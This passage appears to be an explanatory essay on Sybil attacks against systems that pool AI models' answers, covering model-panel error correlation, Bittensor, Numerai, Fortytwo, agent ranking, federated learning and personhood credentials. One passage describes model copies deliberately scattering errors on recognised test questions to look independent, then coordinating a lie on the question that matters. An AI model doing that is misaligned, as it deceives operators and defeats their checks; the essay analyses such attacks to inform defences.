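Panels of different models were worth about one to four independent voices. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the effective number of independent voices above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that groups of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same kind of task.

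The evidence is mixed on whether an operator does better by admitting only one model per developer. In *SynthAVE*, models from the same family had an error correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for models from different families. In Kohli's main test, the gap was much smaller, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also found that a shared training lineage did not predict correlated errors.

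The high correlation among the strongest models may partly reflect wrong reference answers in the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged about 92% accuracy in Hossain and colleagues' comparison. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and each model independently erred on 5% of items, their measured accuracy would be about 92%. Their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, because models are marked wrong when they answer mislabelled items correctly. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation among the smaller models, but those models were right only about 63% of the time, so a few bad labels had little effect.

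A higher effective number does not always mean better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six frontier models, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

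### Debate and repeated answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models before any discussion. Each model had a typical error on each question, and the errors in its repeated answers varied independently around it. Averaging removed this variation but left the typical error, so a team of 30 copies had a median of only 1.7% less error than a single agent. If the answers had varied around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Letting the agents discuss a question can make their agreement even less informative.

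Over three rounds of debate, the spread of the agents' answers fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. An operator who looked only at the final answers would see a near-consensus that was almost as wrong as before. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. All the models were relatively small and had their reasoning modes turned off, so stronger models may benefit more from discussion.

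### What an average correlation can hide

An operator can use questions with known answers to estimate how correlated the accounts' errors are, without knowing who owns each account. But Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that panels with the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often all their members are wrong at once.

In an extreme example, three judges are each wrong half the time. In one panel, either none or exactly two of them are wrong, with each of the four possible patterns equally likely. The majority is then wrong 75% of the time, but all three judges are never wrong together. In another panel, either one judge is wrong or all three are, again with four equally likely patterns. The majority is wrong only 25% of the time, but whenever it is, all three judges are wrong. The errors of any two judges are uncorrelated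 in both panels, so the formula gives an effective number of three for each.

Hossain and colleagues produced a similar effect with real judges. They reversed the reference answers on 20% of items, choosing ones where judges with a shared bias had backed the original answer, which now counted as wrong. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet only 79% of the decisions with the broadest support were correct.

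An owner with several accounts could exploit this gap. If the owner can recognise the test questions, it can have its copies make different random mistakes on them, so that their errors look independent. The copies would lose some measured accuracy, but they could then coordinate a lie on the question that matters, as they could under accuracy-weighted forecasting.

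## Token networks that pay anonymous AI models

Some networks let anyone enter an AI model from an anonymous wallet and pay its owner in a cryptocurrency. They do not check who owns a wallet, so their protection against copies depends on how they allocate rewards. If they base rewards on *stake*, the tokens an account has locked up, an owner can divide its stake among several accounts but cannot duplicate it. If they reward each account that has paid a fee or passed a test, an owner can collect several rewards by entering the same model from several accounts.

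### Bittensor's miners and validators

Bittensor consists of *subnets*, each of which is a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing files. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe who takes part in a subnet:

- *Miners* run the models and do the work.
- *Validators* send tasks to the miners and score the results.
- *Delegators* lend their stake to validators and share their earnings.
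- The subnet's creator writes the rules for the tasks and the scoring.

Miners receive 41% of a subnet's newly issued tokens (called TAO), validators and their delegators another 41%, and the creator 18%.

Every 360 blocks, the network takes the stake-weighted median of the validators' scores for each miner and lowers any higher score to that median. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and score a miner at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.3, so the third score drops to 0.3, and the stake-weighted average is 0.26 instead of 0.41. If the third validator splits its stake among five accounts that give the same scores, the result doesn't change, for the same reason as in a sybilproof betting pool.

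The network pays each miner account in proportion to its combined score, regardless of the miner's own stake, so an owner can earn more by registering the same model twice. If 100 equally good miners share 100 tokens a day, each collects 1. An owner who registers a second copy then holds two of 101 accounts and collects 1.98 tokens a day. If the subnet is full and the copy displaces an equally good miner, the owner collects 2.

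Each account needs a slot in the subnet, for which its owner pays a registration fee in TAO that varies with demand. Both accounts can send the same answers, so the slot is the main expense. If the slot lasts 30 days, the copy is profitable at any fee below about 29 tokens. The subnet's creator can also write rules against copying, for example by paying only the best model, so that a copy of that model just shares its prize. The gain from copying therefore differs between subnets.

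### Copying other validators' scores

Validators earn more if their scores are close to the stake-weighted median, so a validator can submit scores that others have published and earn rewards without testing any miners. Lui and Sun call this "weight copying" and suggest changing validators' rewards to discourage it.

A copier can match the consensus better than an honest validator. Suppose nine validators with equal stakes score a miner, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the consensus be the average of their scores. An honest score typically differs from this average by 0.094. If a tenth validator with little stake submits the previous round's average, its score typically differs from the new average by only 0.047, provided the miner's quality has not changed.

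Bittensor's response is a *commit-reveal* scheme. Validators publish a cryptographic commitment that fixes their scores without showing them, and the scores become readable only after a delay. A copier must therefore use old scores. In the example, old scores match the consensus worse than honest scores only if the miner's true score typically changes by more than about 0.08 during the delay. Copying can remain profitable where miners' quality is stable.

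The scheme also cannot prevent validators from exchanging scores privately, or one owner from committing the same scores from several accounts. That owner gains no extra reward, because validators' rewards depend on stake, not the number of accounts. But the copied scores are epistemic Sybils in Bara's sense, since they put more stake behind a judgement without adding evidence for it.

### The developers' analysis of attacks

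In *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring* (2023), Luus, Steeves and colleagues at the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, analysed an attack on the network by a group that favours itself. In their model, an honest side scores everyone accurately, while a "cabal" with less than half of the stake can give itself any score. Half of the rewards go to those who receive good scores, and half to those who gave the scores, in proportion to the stake behind them. Rewards become new stake, so a side that earns a smaller share of the rewards than it holds of the stake gradually loses influence.

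Their correction works in three rounds. In each round, the network calculates a consensus score for each side, giving more weight to larger stakes and higher scores, and lowers any score above that consensus. The table applies their formulas to an honest side that has 60% of the stake and does 75% of the useful work.

| Cabal's score for itself | Honest side's rewards without correction | Honest side's rewards with correction |
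|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56.5% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 66.3% |

Without the correction, the honest side earns less than 60% and its share shrinks, whereas the correction makes its share grow. Luus and colleagues conclude that an honest side with 60% of the stake keeps its share whatever scores the cabal submits, if the honest side does at least 75% of the useful work. A cabal with 40% of the stake may therefore succeed if it does more than 25% of the work. The larger the honest side's stake, the more of the work it has to do to keep its share.

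They also found that a cabal could profit from work that honest participants consider worthless, because only the cabal scored that work and so also collected the reward for scoring it. Their remedy withholds most of a participant's reward unless validators with enough stake score that participant above zero. This stops an owner from registering useless miners and having only its own validators score them.

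Luus and colleagues extend the model to teams with many accounts and show that splitting a team does not change its total score. But they fix each team's share of the useful work in advance, and copies can increase that share. Suppose the cabal owns one of ten equally good miners, so honest validators give it 10% of their scores. If it registers three more copies of its miner and the validators score each account by its answers, it gets 31%. If the cabal also has 40% of the stake and scores itself at 0.8, the honest side's share of the rewards drops to 58.7%. That is less than its 60% of the stake, so its influence starts to shrink. An owner can therefore use extra slots to weaken stake-based protection. The analysis does not include the cost of those slots.

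### Independent measurements of Bittensor

Lui and Sun of FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, measured how concentrated the stake was. Their data cover 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake.

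These percentages include miners, whose pay does not formally depend on their stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. One owner may have several large wallets, so fewer people than wallets may control a majority. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and the distribution may have changed since.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated more closely with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their "trust" score (0.1 to 0.3), and concluded that the network pays too little for quality. The evidence for this is weak. Successful miners may have large stakes because they keep their earnings in the network. Trust may also be a poor measure of quality. Luus and colleagues define it as the amount of stake that gives a participant any score above zero, so a mediocre miner can have as much trust as an excellent one.

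Two of Lui and Sun's proposed remedies would encourage Sybil attacks. The first is to cap each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, which they calculate would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority. But they tested the cap on data from a period when large holders had no reason to split their wallets. An owner could get around the cap with extra wallets, as with a maximum stake in a betting pool. The second is to count stake by a concave function, which gives each additional token less weight. If this function were the square root, 100 tokens would count as 10 in one wallet and as 20 in four equal wallets.

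Neither paper measures how many miners are duplicates. Lui and Sun's records contain wallets, stakes, rewards and trust scores, but not the miners' answers. A researcher could send the same prompts to every miner in a subnet and compare the answers. This would show which miners run the same model, but not which have the same owner.

### Stakes on predictions at Numerai

Numerai is a hedge fund that combines outside data scientists' stock-market predictions into a *Meta Model*. Participants stake the fund's token, NMR, on their models, and a model's weight in the Meta Model is proportional to its stake. Participants earn more NMR for good predictions and lose part of their stake for bad ones.

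Numerai has changed its payout formula several times. One component has been *meta model contribution*, or MMC, which pays for what a model adds to the existing ensemble. If all predictions have a standard deviation of 1, it is

MMC = c − ρ × c_M.

Here c is the covariance of the model's predictions with the outcomes, c_M is the same covariance for the Meta Model, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. If a model copies the Meta Model, ρ is 1 and c equals c_M, so its MMC is 0.

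Payouts and weights are both proportional to stake, so an owner gains nothing by splitting a stake between two accounts that run the same model. Adding stake earns the owner more, but the extra tokens earn less than the first ones. Suppose the owner's model is as accurate as the other participants' combined predictions and uncorrelated with them, and the others have staked 90 tokens. With 10 tokens, the owner's MMC is 0.88c. With 20 tokens, it is 0.74c, because the Meta Model resembles the owner's model more closely. Doubling the stake therefore raises the MMC payment by only 69%, whether the new tokens go into the old account or a second one.

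Unlike leave-one-out payments, MMC still rewards the owner's two accounts for what their model adds to the rest of the ensemble. But the owner earns less when other people copy the model's predictions. If a rival obtains the predictions and stakes 10 tokens on them, the owner's MMC payment falls from 8.8c to 7.4c.

Numerai allows one participant to run several models. Payouts are proportional to stake, so Numerai has little reason to forbid this, and participants may want to spread their risk over different models. Numerai does not publish individual submissions, so outsiders cannot measure how many staked models are copies.

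### Admission tests and reputation in Fortytwo

Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network whose members, called *nodes*, answer the same question and then judge one another's answers. It works as follows:

1. A new node has to solve enough test problems in its chosen fields. The network varies the problems at random, so an owner cannot simply reuse one account's answers for another.
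2. Each node answers the user's question. If there are N answers, it then compares up to 3N random pairs, leaving out its own answer, and explains its choices.
3. The network turns the comparisons into a ranking with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to nodes with a better reputation.
4. A node's reputation rises if its answers win and its comparisons agree with the final ranking. If its reputation falls too low, it has to take the test again.

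The test requires computing time for every account, but not a new model. A model that has passed once can pass again, and its copy can then build up the same reputation. Suppose 35 equally good nodes share the rewards in proportion to reputation. An owner who adds a second account with the same model raises their share from 2.9% to 5.6%, but has to pay for the test and for running another node. The two accounts can also judge each other's answers, which defeats the purpose of the ban on nodes judging their own.

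To detect such favouritism, the network records how often one node ranks another in the top half. With 35 nodes, random rankings would give a rate of about 51%, and Larin and colleagues suggest a threshold 1.2 times as high, or 62%. Above it, the network multiplies the node's weight by

exp(−λ × (rate − threshold)),

with λ between 10 and 20. If λ is 10, accounts that always favour each other keep only 2% of their weight. But accounts that usually judge honestly and collude only on a few important questions can stay below the threshold.

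The formula can also penalise excellent nodes. If a node's answers deserve to be in the top half in 90% of rounds, an honest judge exceeds the threshold, and the formula cuts the weight by 94%. A fairer test would compare one judge's support for a node with that of the other judges.

Larin and colleagues report simulations in which extra accounts are never profitable if λ is above 10 and the admission test costs much more than running a node. But their revenue formula is stricter than the detection rule, because it has no threshold and multiplies an account's income by exp(−λ × rate). Two accounts that rank each other in the top half only as often as chance predicts would lose 99% of their income, even though the detection rule would not penalise them. The simulations therefore do not show that copies are unprofitable for an owner whose accounts judge honestly.

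The network's main evaluation used about 35 nodes running three models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the network reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. When all nodes used the same temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, accuracy fell to 75.8%. Repeated runs of one model can be useful if their answers differ, so removing every copy might lower accuracy.

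Larin and colleagues also tested nodes that gave random or hostile rankings. Accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of the nodes did this. That share is below the classical limit of one third, although they say the network tolerates more than that limit. The experiments measured the quality of the answers, not what an owner could earn with several accounts.

### Agents that raise their rank by calling one another

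In a marketplace where AI agents hire other agents, a high rank can bring in paid work. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called *AgentRank-UC*, which combines how often others use an agent with how well it performs. The usage score works like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. An agent's score is

α × (score passed on by its callers) + (1 − α) × (its starting share).

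Each caller passes on its own score in proportion to the calls it makes. By default, all accounts have equal starting shares.

Suppose α is 0.85, 100 agents are equally good, and each has 1% of the total usage score. One owner then opens a second account and has the two accounts call only each other, while the other agents call each of the two as often as they call anyone else. The pair keeps most of the score it receives, so the owner's share rises from 1% to about 12%.

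AgentRank-UC is designed to limit this gain by multiplying a power of the usage score by a power of the competence score. If the two scores have equal weight and the competence scores do not change, the pair's share falls to about 5%, still five times the owner's share with one account.

But the same calls can raise the competence score, because it also passes from caller to agent, in proportion to the number of calls and how well they went. If an account calls only one other agent, everything it passes on goes to that agent, even if the reported results are poor. If the competence score also uses a factor of 0.85, the pair gets about 12% of both scores and of the final ranking. Krishanamachari and Rajesh's proof of resistance to Sybil attacks assumes that collusion leaves competence scores unchanged. Even under that assumption, the proof guarantees only that the colluding accounts receive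 less than 100% of the total.

They also simulated a group of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that preferred to call one another. Across three kinds of task, the group received the following shares of the total rank:

| Ranking method | Colluding group's share |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Competence only | 8–9% |
| Actual success rates | 6–7% |

AgentRank-UC was harder to manipulate than ranking by usage alone but easier to manipulate than ranking by competence alone. The simulated agents reported the real results of their calls, so the experiment did not test false reports of success. It also did not use data from a real marketplace.

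Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest asking agents to confirm the calls they receive and auditing 1% to 5% of the links between callers and agents. Neither check necessarily exposes an owner whose accounts call each other, because the calls are genuine and both sides confirm them. They also recommend watching for tightly connected groups, limiting the influence of new accounts, and giving verified accounts larger starting shares. The larger shares would help against copies only if verification limits how many accounts one owner can hold, as proofs of personhood are meant to do.

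## What identity checks can and cannot establish

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on knowing which accounts have the same owner. Douceur's 2002 paper explains why this is so hard to determine. In his model, computers with no prior knowledge of one another exchange messages over a shared network. Each can learn about the others only by relying on a trusted authority, testing them itself, or using reports from members it has already accepted.

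Without an authority, two accounts can prove directly that they have different owners only by completing a task that no single owner could complete. For example, the operator could give every account a computationally demanding puzzle with a time limit. But the weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an owner with 100 times that participant's computing power can solve the puzzles for 100 accounts. A company with a data centre has far more than 100 times the computing power of a hobbyist with one computer.

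The operator also has to test all accounts at the same time. If it tests them one after another, an owner can use the same computer for each test, and the test doesn't limit how many accounts they hold. The Fortytwo network's admission test has this weakness, because nodes take it as they join. Douceur describes a storage test that avoids this problem. The operator sends each account a large file of random data and keeps asking for excerpts, so an owner has to store all the files at once. But the files also fill most of an honest participant's storage.

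Identity checks are weaker when members can vouch for newcomers. Suppose a network admits any account that five members vouch for. Five colluding members can then admit unlimited false accounts, and so can one attacker who can pass the entry test as five accounts. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can gain multiple accounts. In a network with 100 honest members, the attacker can use a different name with each group of five and collect 20 accounts.

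Douceur concludes that a system without an authority is safe only if all members have nearly equal resources, all of them test every account at the same time, and a newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are faulty members in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. Some systems that appear to have no authority rely on one indirectly. For instance, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the bodies that allocate those addresses.

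An authority alone does not solve the problem, because it still has to make sure that nobody enrols twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for this. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Hospitals that train a shared model

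Public bodies license hospitals, so hospitals already have suitable authorities. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested how much checking these licences would help in *federated learning*, which lets hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. In each round, every hospital trains the current model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters, called an update, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to hospitals that claim more records. An owner who registers extra accounts therefore gains weight in the average.

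The experiment used 546,028 hospital admissions, 2.16% of which ended in death. Tertulino and colleagues divided them among ten simulated hospitals of very different sizes and trained a small neural network to recognise the fatal cases from seven facts, such as the patient's age and number of diagnoses. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without an attack, plain averaging reached an AUC of about 0.87 after 50 rounds.

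In the attacks, between 2 and 15 Sybil accounts joined in round 10. When they all sent the same meaningless update, two of them (17% of participants) lowered the AUC to 0.83, and five (33%) lowered it to 0.57. Tertulino and colleagues compared plain averaging with several defences, including these three:

- The coordinator takes the median of each parameter instead of the average.
- A method called FoolsGold gives less weight to accounts whose past updates resemble one another.
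- An *identity gate* admits only updates from hospitals with a digital credential, which a licensing board or health ministry signs after checking the hospital's papers.

The table shows the AUC when the Sybils sent identical updates and when they trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed.

| Method | 5 Sybils, identical updates | 5 Sybils, reversed outcomes | 10 Sybils, reversed outcomes |
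|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.568 | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate, then averaging | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median works only while the Sybils are a minority. FoolsGold does not need an honest majority, and it kept the AUC at 0.888 even when 60% of the participants were identical Sybils. But when five Sybils varied their updates, its AUC fell to 0.464. The honest hospitals were learning from similar patients, so their updates resembled one another more than the Sybils' did. FoolsGold therefore reduced the honest hospitals' weight instead, and by round 26 the Sybils held all the weight. Similarity measures also miss pure splits of data, which contain no copies to compare.

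In the experiment by Tertulino and colleagues, the credential gate rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register during training. With identical Sybils, the average AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. With 15 Sybils that varied their updates or reversed the outcomes, each run's final AUC was within 0.01 of its value without an attack. These results were guaranteed if the software worked, because the coordinator never used the Sybils' updates. The experiment did not test whether somebody could obtain a credential for a hospital that does not exist. The researchers assume that the licensing body is honest and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

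The gate also does not stop a licensed hospital from sending harmful updates. When the largest hospital reversed the outcomes in its records, the gate with plain averaging reached an AUC of 0.89 and 0.87 in two runs but 0.48 in a third. When the two largest hospitals did so, the AUCs were 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20. Combining the gate with the median kept the average AUC at 0.89 in both cases, and Tertulino and colleagues recommend this combination.

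If each licensed hospital gets one credential, the median protects the model as long as attackers run fewer than half of the hospitals. A company that owns six of ten hospitals would have six valid credentials and could control the median. The credentials identify only the hospitals, so an operator who wants to count owners would also need to know who owns each one.

The evidence is also limited because all ten simulated hospitals used records from one hospital system, each result is an average of three to five runs, and the attacks were simple and not designed to cause a particular error. More sophisticated attacks would probably do more damage to the median and FoolsGold, but they would still need a credential to get past the gate.

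Tertulino and colleagues enforced the gate with a program on a blockchain, but they acknowledge that ordinary digital certificates from the same authority would exclude the same Sybil accounts at negligible cost. The blockchain lets every hospital check which updates the coordinator was allowed to use without trusting the coordinator's own records. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that each ten-hospital round costs about $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a network built on top of it.

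### Charging for every account

An operator without a trusted authority can charge a fee for each account. Suppose n owners hold the same data, and their accounts share a prize V equally. With one account each, every owner receives V/n. An owner who adds a copy holds two of the n + 1 accounts, so the copy brings in

2V/(n + 1) − V/n = V(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)).

A fee of this size removes the gain and deters further copies, which bring in less than the first. But honest participants have to pay it too. It takes (n − 1)/(n + 1) of their income, which is a third with two owners and nine elevenths with ten.

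If ten owners share $1,100, for example, each receives $110. A second account would raise one owner's income to $200, so the fee has to be $90, and an honest participant keeps only $20. The operator cannot fix this by adding the fees to the prize. With a prize of V, m accounts and a fee of F, each account would receive (V + mF)/m and pay F, which leaves V/m, as if there were no fee. Returning one fee to each owner would work, but the operator would have to know who the owners are.

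The fee can be lower if the participants' data differ, as in the data-market benchmark, where 37% of an honest provider's payment was enough. It still has to match what a copy can earn, so it rises with the prize. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object that paid barriers in general burden people with low incomes most and do not stop the most profitable abuse.

A refundable deposit can be much cheaper for honest participants if the operator has some chance of catching copies. Suppose the owners in the example share the $1,100 every month, and the operator catches one in ten second accounts and keeps the deposit. A deposit of $900 then costs a cheating owner $90 on average, which cancels the gain. An honest participant loses only the interest, about $3.75 a month at 5% a year. If the operator also wrongly accuses one in 100 honest participants each month and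 keeps their deposits, the average monthly cost to an honest participant rises by $9.

Without any detection, a deposit deters copies only through lost interest. It would have to be $21,600 per account, and honest participants would again lose $90 a month. Stakes in a sybilproof betting pool instead remove any benefit from having extra accounts.

### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose *personhood credentials*, which let people prove to online services that they are human without revealing who they are. A person enrols with an issuer, which checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. The check has to include something that happened offline, since AI systems can already imitate people on a screen. A government could, for instance, offer one credential to everyone with a tax number. The credential does not need biometric data such as an iris scan.

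When signing up for a service, the holder uses a *zero-knowledge proof* (a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else) to show that they have a valid credential. The service sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever the holder returns, but the holder has a different pseudonym at every other service. The issuer cannot trace where holders use their credentials, even if it colludes with the services.

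Giving each person a single pseudonym would solve several problems in the schemes above. A prediction market could give each person one starting balance, and a forecaster with a bad record could not simply return under a new name. The pseudonym must stay the same when the issuer renews an expired credential. Otherwise, every renewal would give the owner a clean record.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist side by side, each with a limit of one credential per person. This keeps people from depending on a single institution, but it also lets one person hold a credential from each issuer. If a contest with 20 equally good entrants accepts credentials from three issuers, an owner who enters three times while the others enter once raises their chance of winning from 5% to about 14%. The organiser can prevent this by accepting credentials from only one issuer, but that excludes anyone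 who cannot enrol with it.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass personhood checks and then hand their accounts to bots. They suggest short expiry dates and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. Limiting each person to one account per service also helps, because lenders give up their own place, but this doesn't deter people who never wanted to take part.

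If credentials could be rented, each extra account would cost an attacker the rental price. An attacker who earns $90 from a second account would profit if the credential rents for $30, but not if it rents for more than $90. Honest participants use their own credentials and do not pay this price, which is an advantage over a fee per account.

A personhood credential identifies people, but the owner in a Sybil attack may be a company. A firm with 50 willing employees can open 50 accounts without anyone lying about being human. The credential also does not show that its holder does the work. A person can give their account to an AI system after signing up, and a service that forbids this has to look for other signs of AI use, such as activity at all hours.

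AI participants are welcome in many of these schemes. Adler and colleagues suggest that people use their credentials to vouch for AI agents that act on their behalf. A service could then see that several agents belong to the same person without learning who that person is. One person may lawfully run many agents, and the operator can allow this by having them share a single vote or starting weight.

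### Identifiers for agents and signed records

An agent has no body or birth certificate that an issuer could check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that personhood checks based on biometrics or social ties do not work for agents, because anyone can duplicate an agent at almost no cost. It suggests a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the agent's operator, or a stake as possible substitutes, but notes that no current standard guarantees that agents are distinct. Reid and colleagues also write that controls for multi-agent systems depend on missing infrastructure, including agent identity standards.

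*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence about an agent: a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a signed delegation from an accountable human. The table compares what these and other checks certify.

| Check | What it certifies | What an owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person with no other credential from that issuer | Rent credentials or use those of employees |
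| Institutional credential | An authority recognises the institution | Own several institutions |
| Agent's cryptographic key | The account has the same key as before | Create more keys |
| Model fingerprint | The agent uses a particular model | Alter each copy slightly |
| Signed delegation | A certain person answers for the agent | Spread agents among several people |
| Signed provenance | The holder of a key signed the record | Sign a false record |

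Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. Any limit on the number of agents must therefore come from the human who delegates authority or from the collateral the framework ties to an agent's actions. If the operator does not verify the humans, an owner can invent a human for each agent.

A matching model fingerprint can also mislead an operator, because two unrelated owners may run the same model. A fingerprint that identifies the exact model file changes when the owner alters a single parameter, so two nearly identical agents can have different fingerprints.

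*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) ties an agent's identity even more closely to its model by computing the parameters of the agent's neural network from its private key. A public blockchain checks that the two match every time the agent's recorded state changes, so an impostor with another model cannot take over the agent's identity. This makes an agent accountable for its history, but an owner who generates ten keys still gets ten valid agents, each with a different network.

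Signed provenance can similarly confirm who sent an update without confirming that the underlying data are accurate. In the hospital experiment, each update came with a record of its sender, and the coordinator rejected substituted updates. When licensed hospitals reversed the outcomes in their patient records, their updates still passed because the hospitals had sent them. On a panel of agents, a signed list of the documents each agent read would help the operator discount repeated evidence only if the list were complete.

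Marking content as AI-generated would help even less. Adler and colleagues give the example of many fake accounts reposting messages written by real people, which makes the messages seem to have more support than they have.

### The Moltbook figures

News reports in early 2026 about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave an idea of how many agents one owner might run. On 6 February, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners. The agent count was the site's own, from the day before. The owner count came from the security company Wiz, whose findings Fortune (2026) had already quoted on 2 February.

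Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* is the original source. On 31 January, Wiz told Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read its database. The database listed 1.5 million agents and just over 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Dividing the later figure of 1.6 million agents by 17,000 gives 94, but the two counts are from different days.

The 17,000 owners are entries in a table of e-mail addresses and account names from the social network X. Nobody had checked that each entry was a different person, so one person could appear several times. The number of agents is even less reliable. According to Wiz, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could post as agents without using AI. A few owners may therefore account for most of the registrations, and many of the agents may never have done anything.

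The figures show that the number of accounts on an open site can be a poor guide to the number of owners. Agents on Moltbook could vote and build a reputation, so an owner with 88 agents had 88 possible votes. Wiz did not measure how many owners used their agents this way. The link between an agent and its owner was also insecure until the site closed the gap, because the database exposed the keys needed to post under an agent's name.

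### Privacy, exclusion and control

Identity checks may discourage people from speaking freely if they fear that someone will connect their accounts to their legal names. Adler and colleagues reply that a personhood credential contains no name and that its pseudonyms cannot be linked. This answers the objection for the credential itself, but they concede that websites can still recognise people by other means, such as their browser characteristics, and that a dishonest service could trick users into uploading their passports. Some people may also stay silent because they do not trust the cryptography, even if it works.

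How much privacy participants lose depends on what the operator already knows. A data market that pays sellers by bank transfer usually learns their names anyway, so a personhood credential would reveal little more. In a network that pays anonymous wallets, any check on owners is a real loss of privacy. Adler and colleagues compare personhood credentials with the more invasive checks they expect services to demand if AI-driven deception keeps growing. Those checks would connect people's legal identities with everything they do online.

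A credential can also exclude people. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, and about 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. They propose having several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence, such as documents, social connections or biometrics. This answers the objection well, but every additional issuer allows an attacker another account. An operator has to decide how many extra accounts per person the scheme can tolerate.

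Issuers would gain considerable power. An issuer could secretly create false credentials and use them itself, reviving the Sybil attack in a form that services would struggle to detect. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, publicly available software and storing as little personal data as possible. They note that some existing systems are tied to cryptocurrencies, which may give issuers a financial interest in enrolment. Some governments have restricted data collection by one such system, Worldcoin, for allegedly breaking local laws, although some restrictions were later lifted.

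Personhood credentials also make wrongful suspensions more serious, because an honest participant who is suspended cannot return with a new account, as they might today. An operator who relies on uncertain evidence, such as similar forecasts, therefore needs to give people a way to appeal.

Adler and colleagues expect less exclusion if services require credentials only for additional features and keep the basic service open. A sybilproof betting pool could do this by accepting stakes from any account, because splitting a stake across accounts gains a bettor nothing, and requiring a credential only from people who want a free starting balance.
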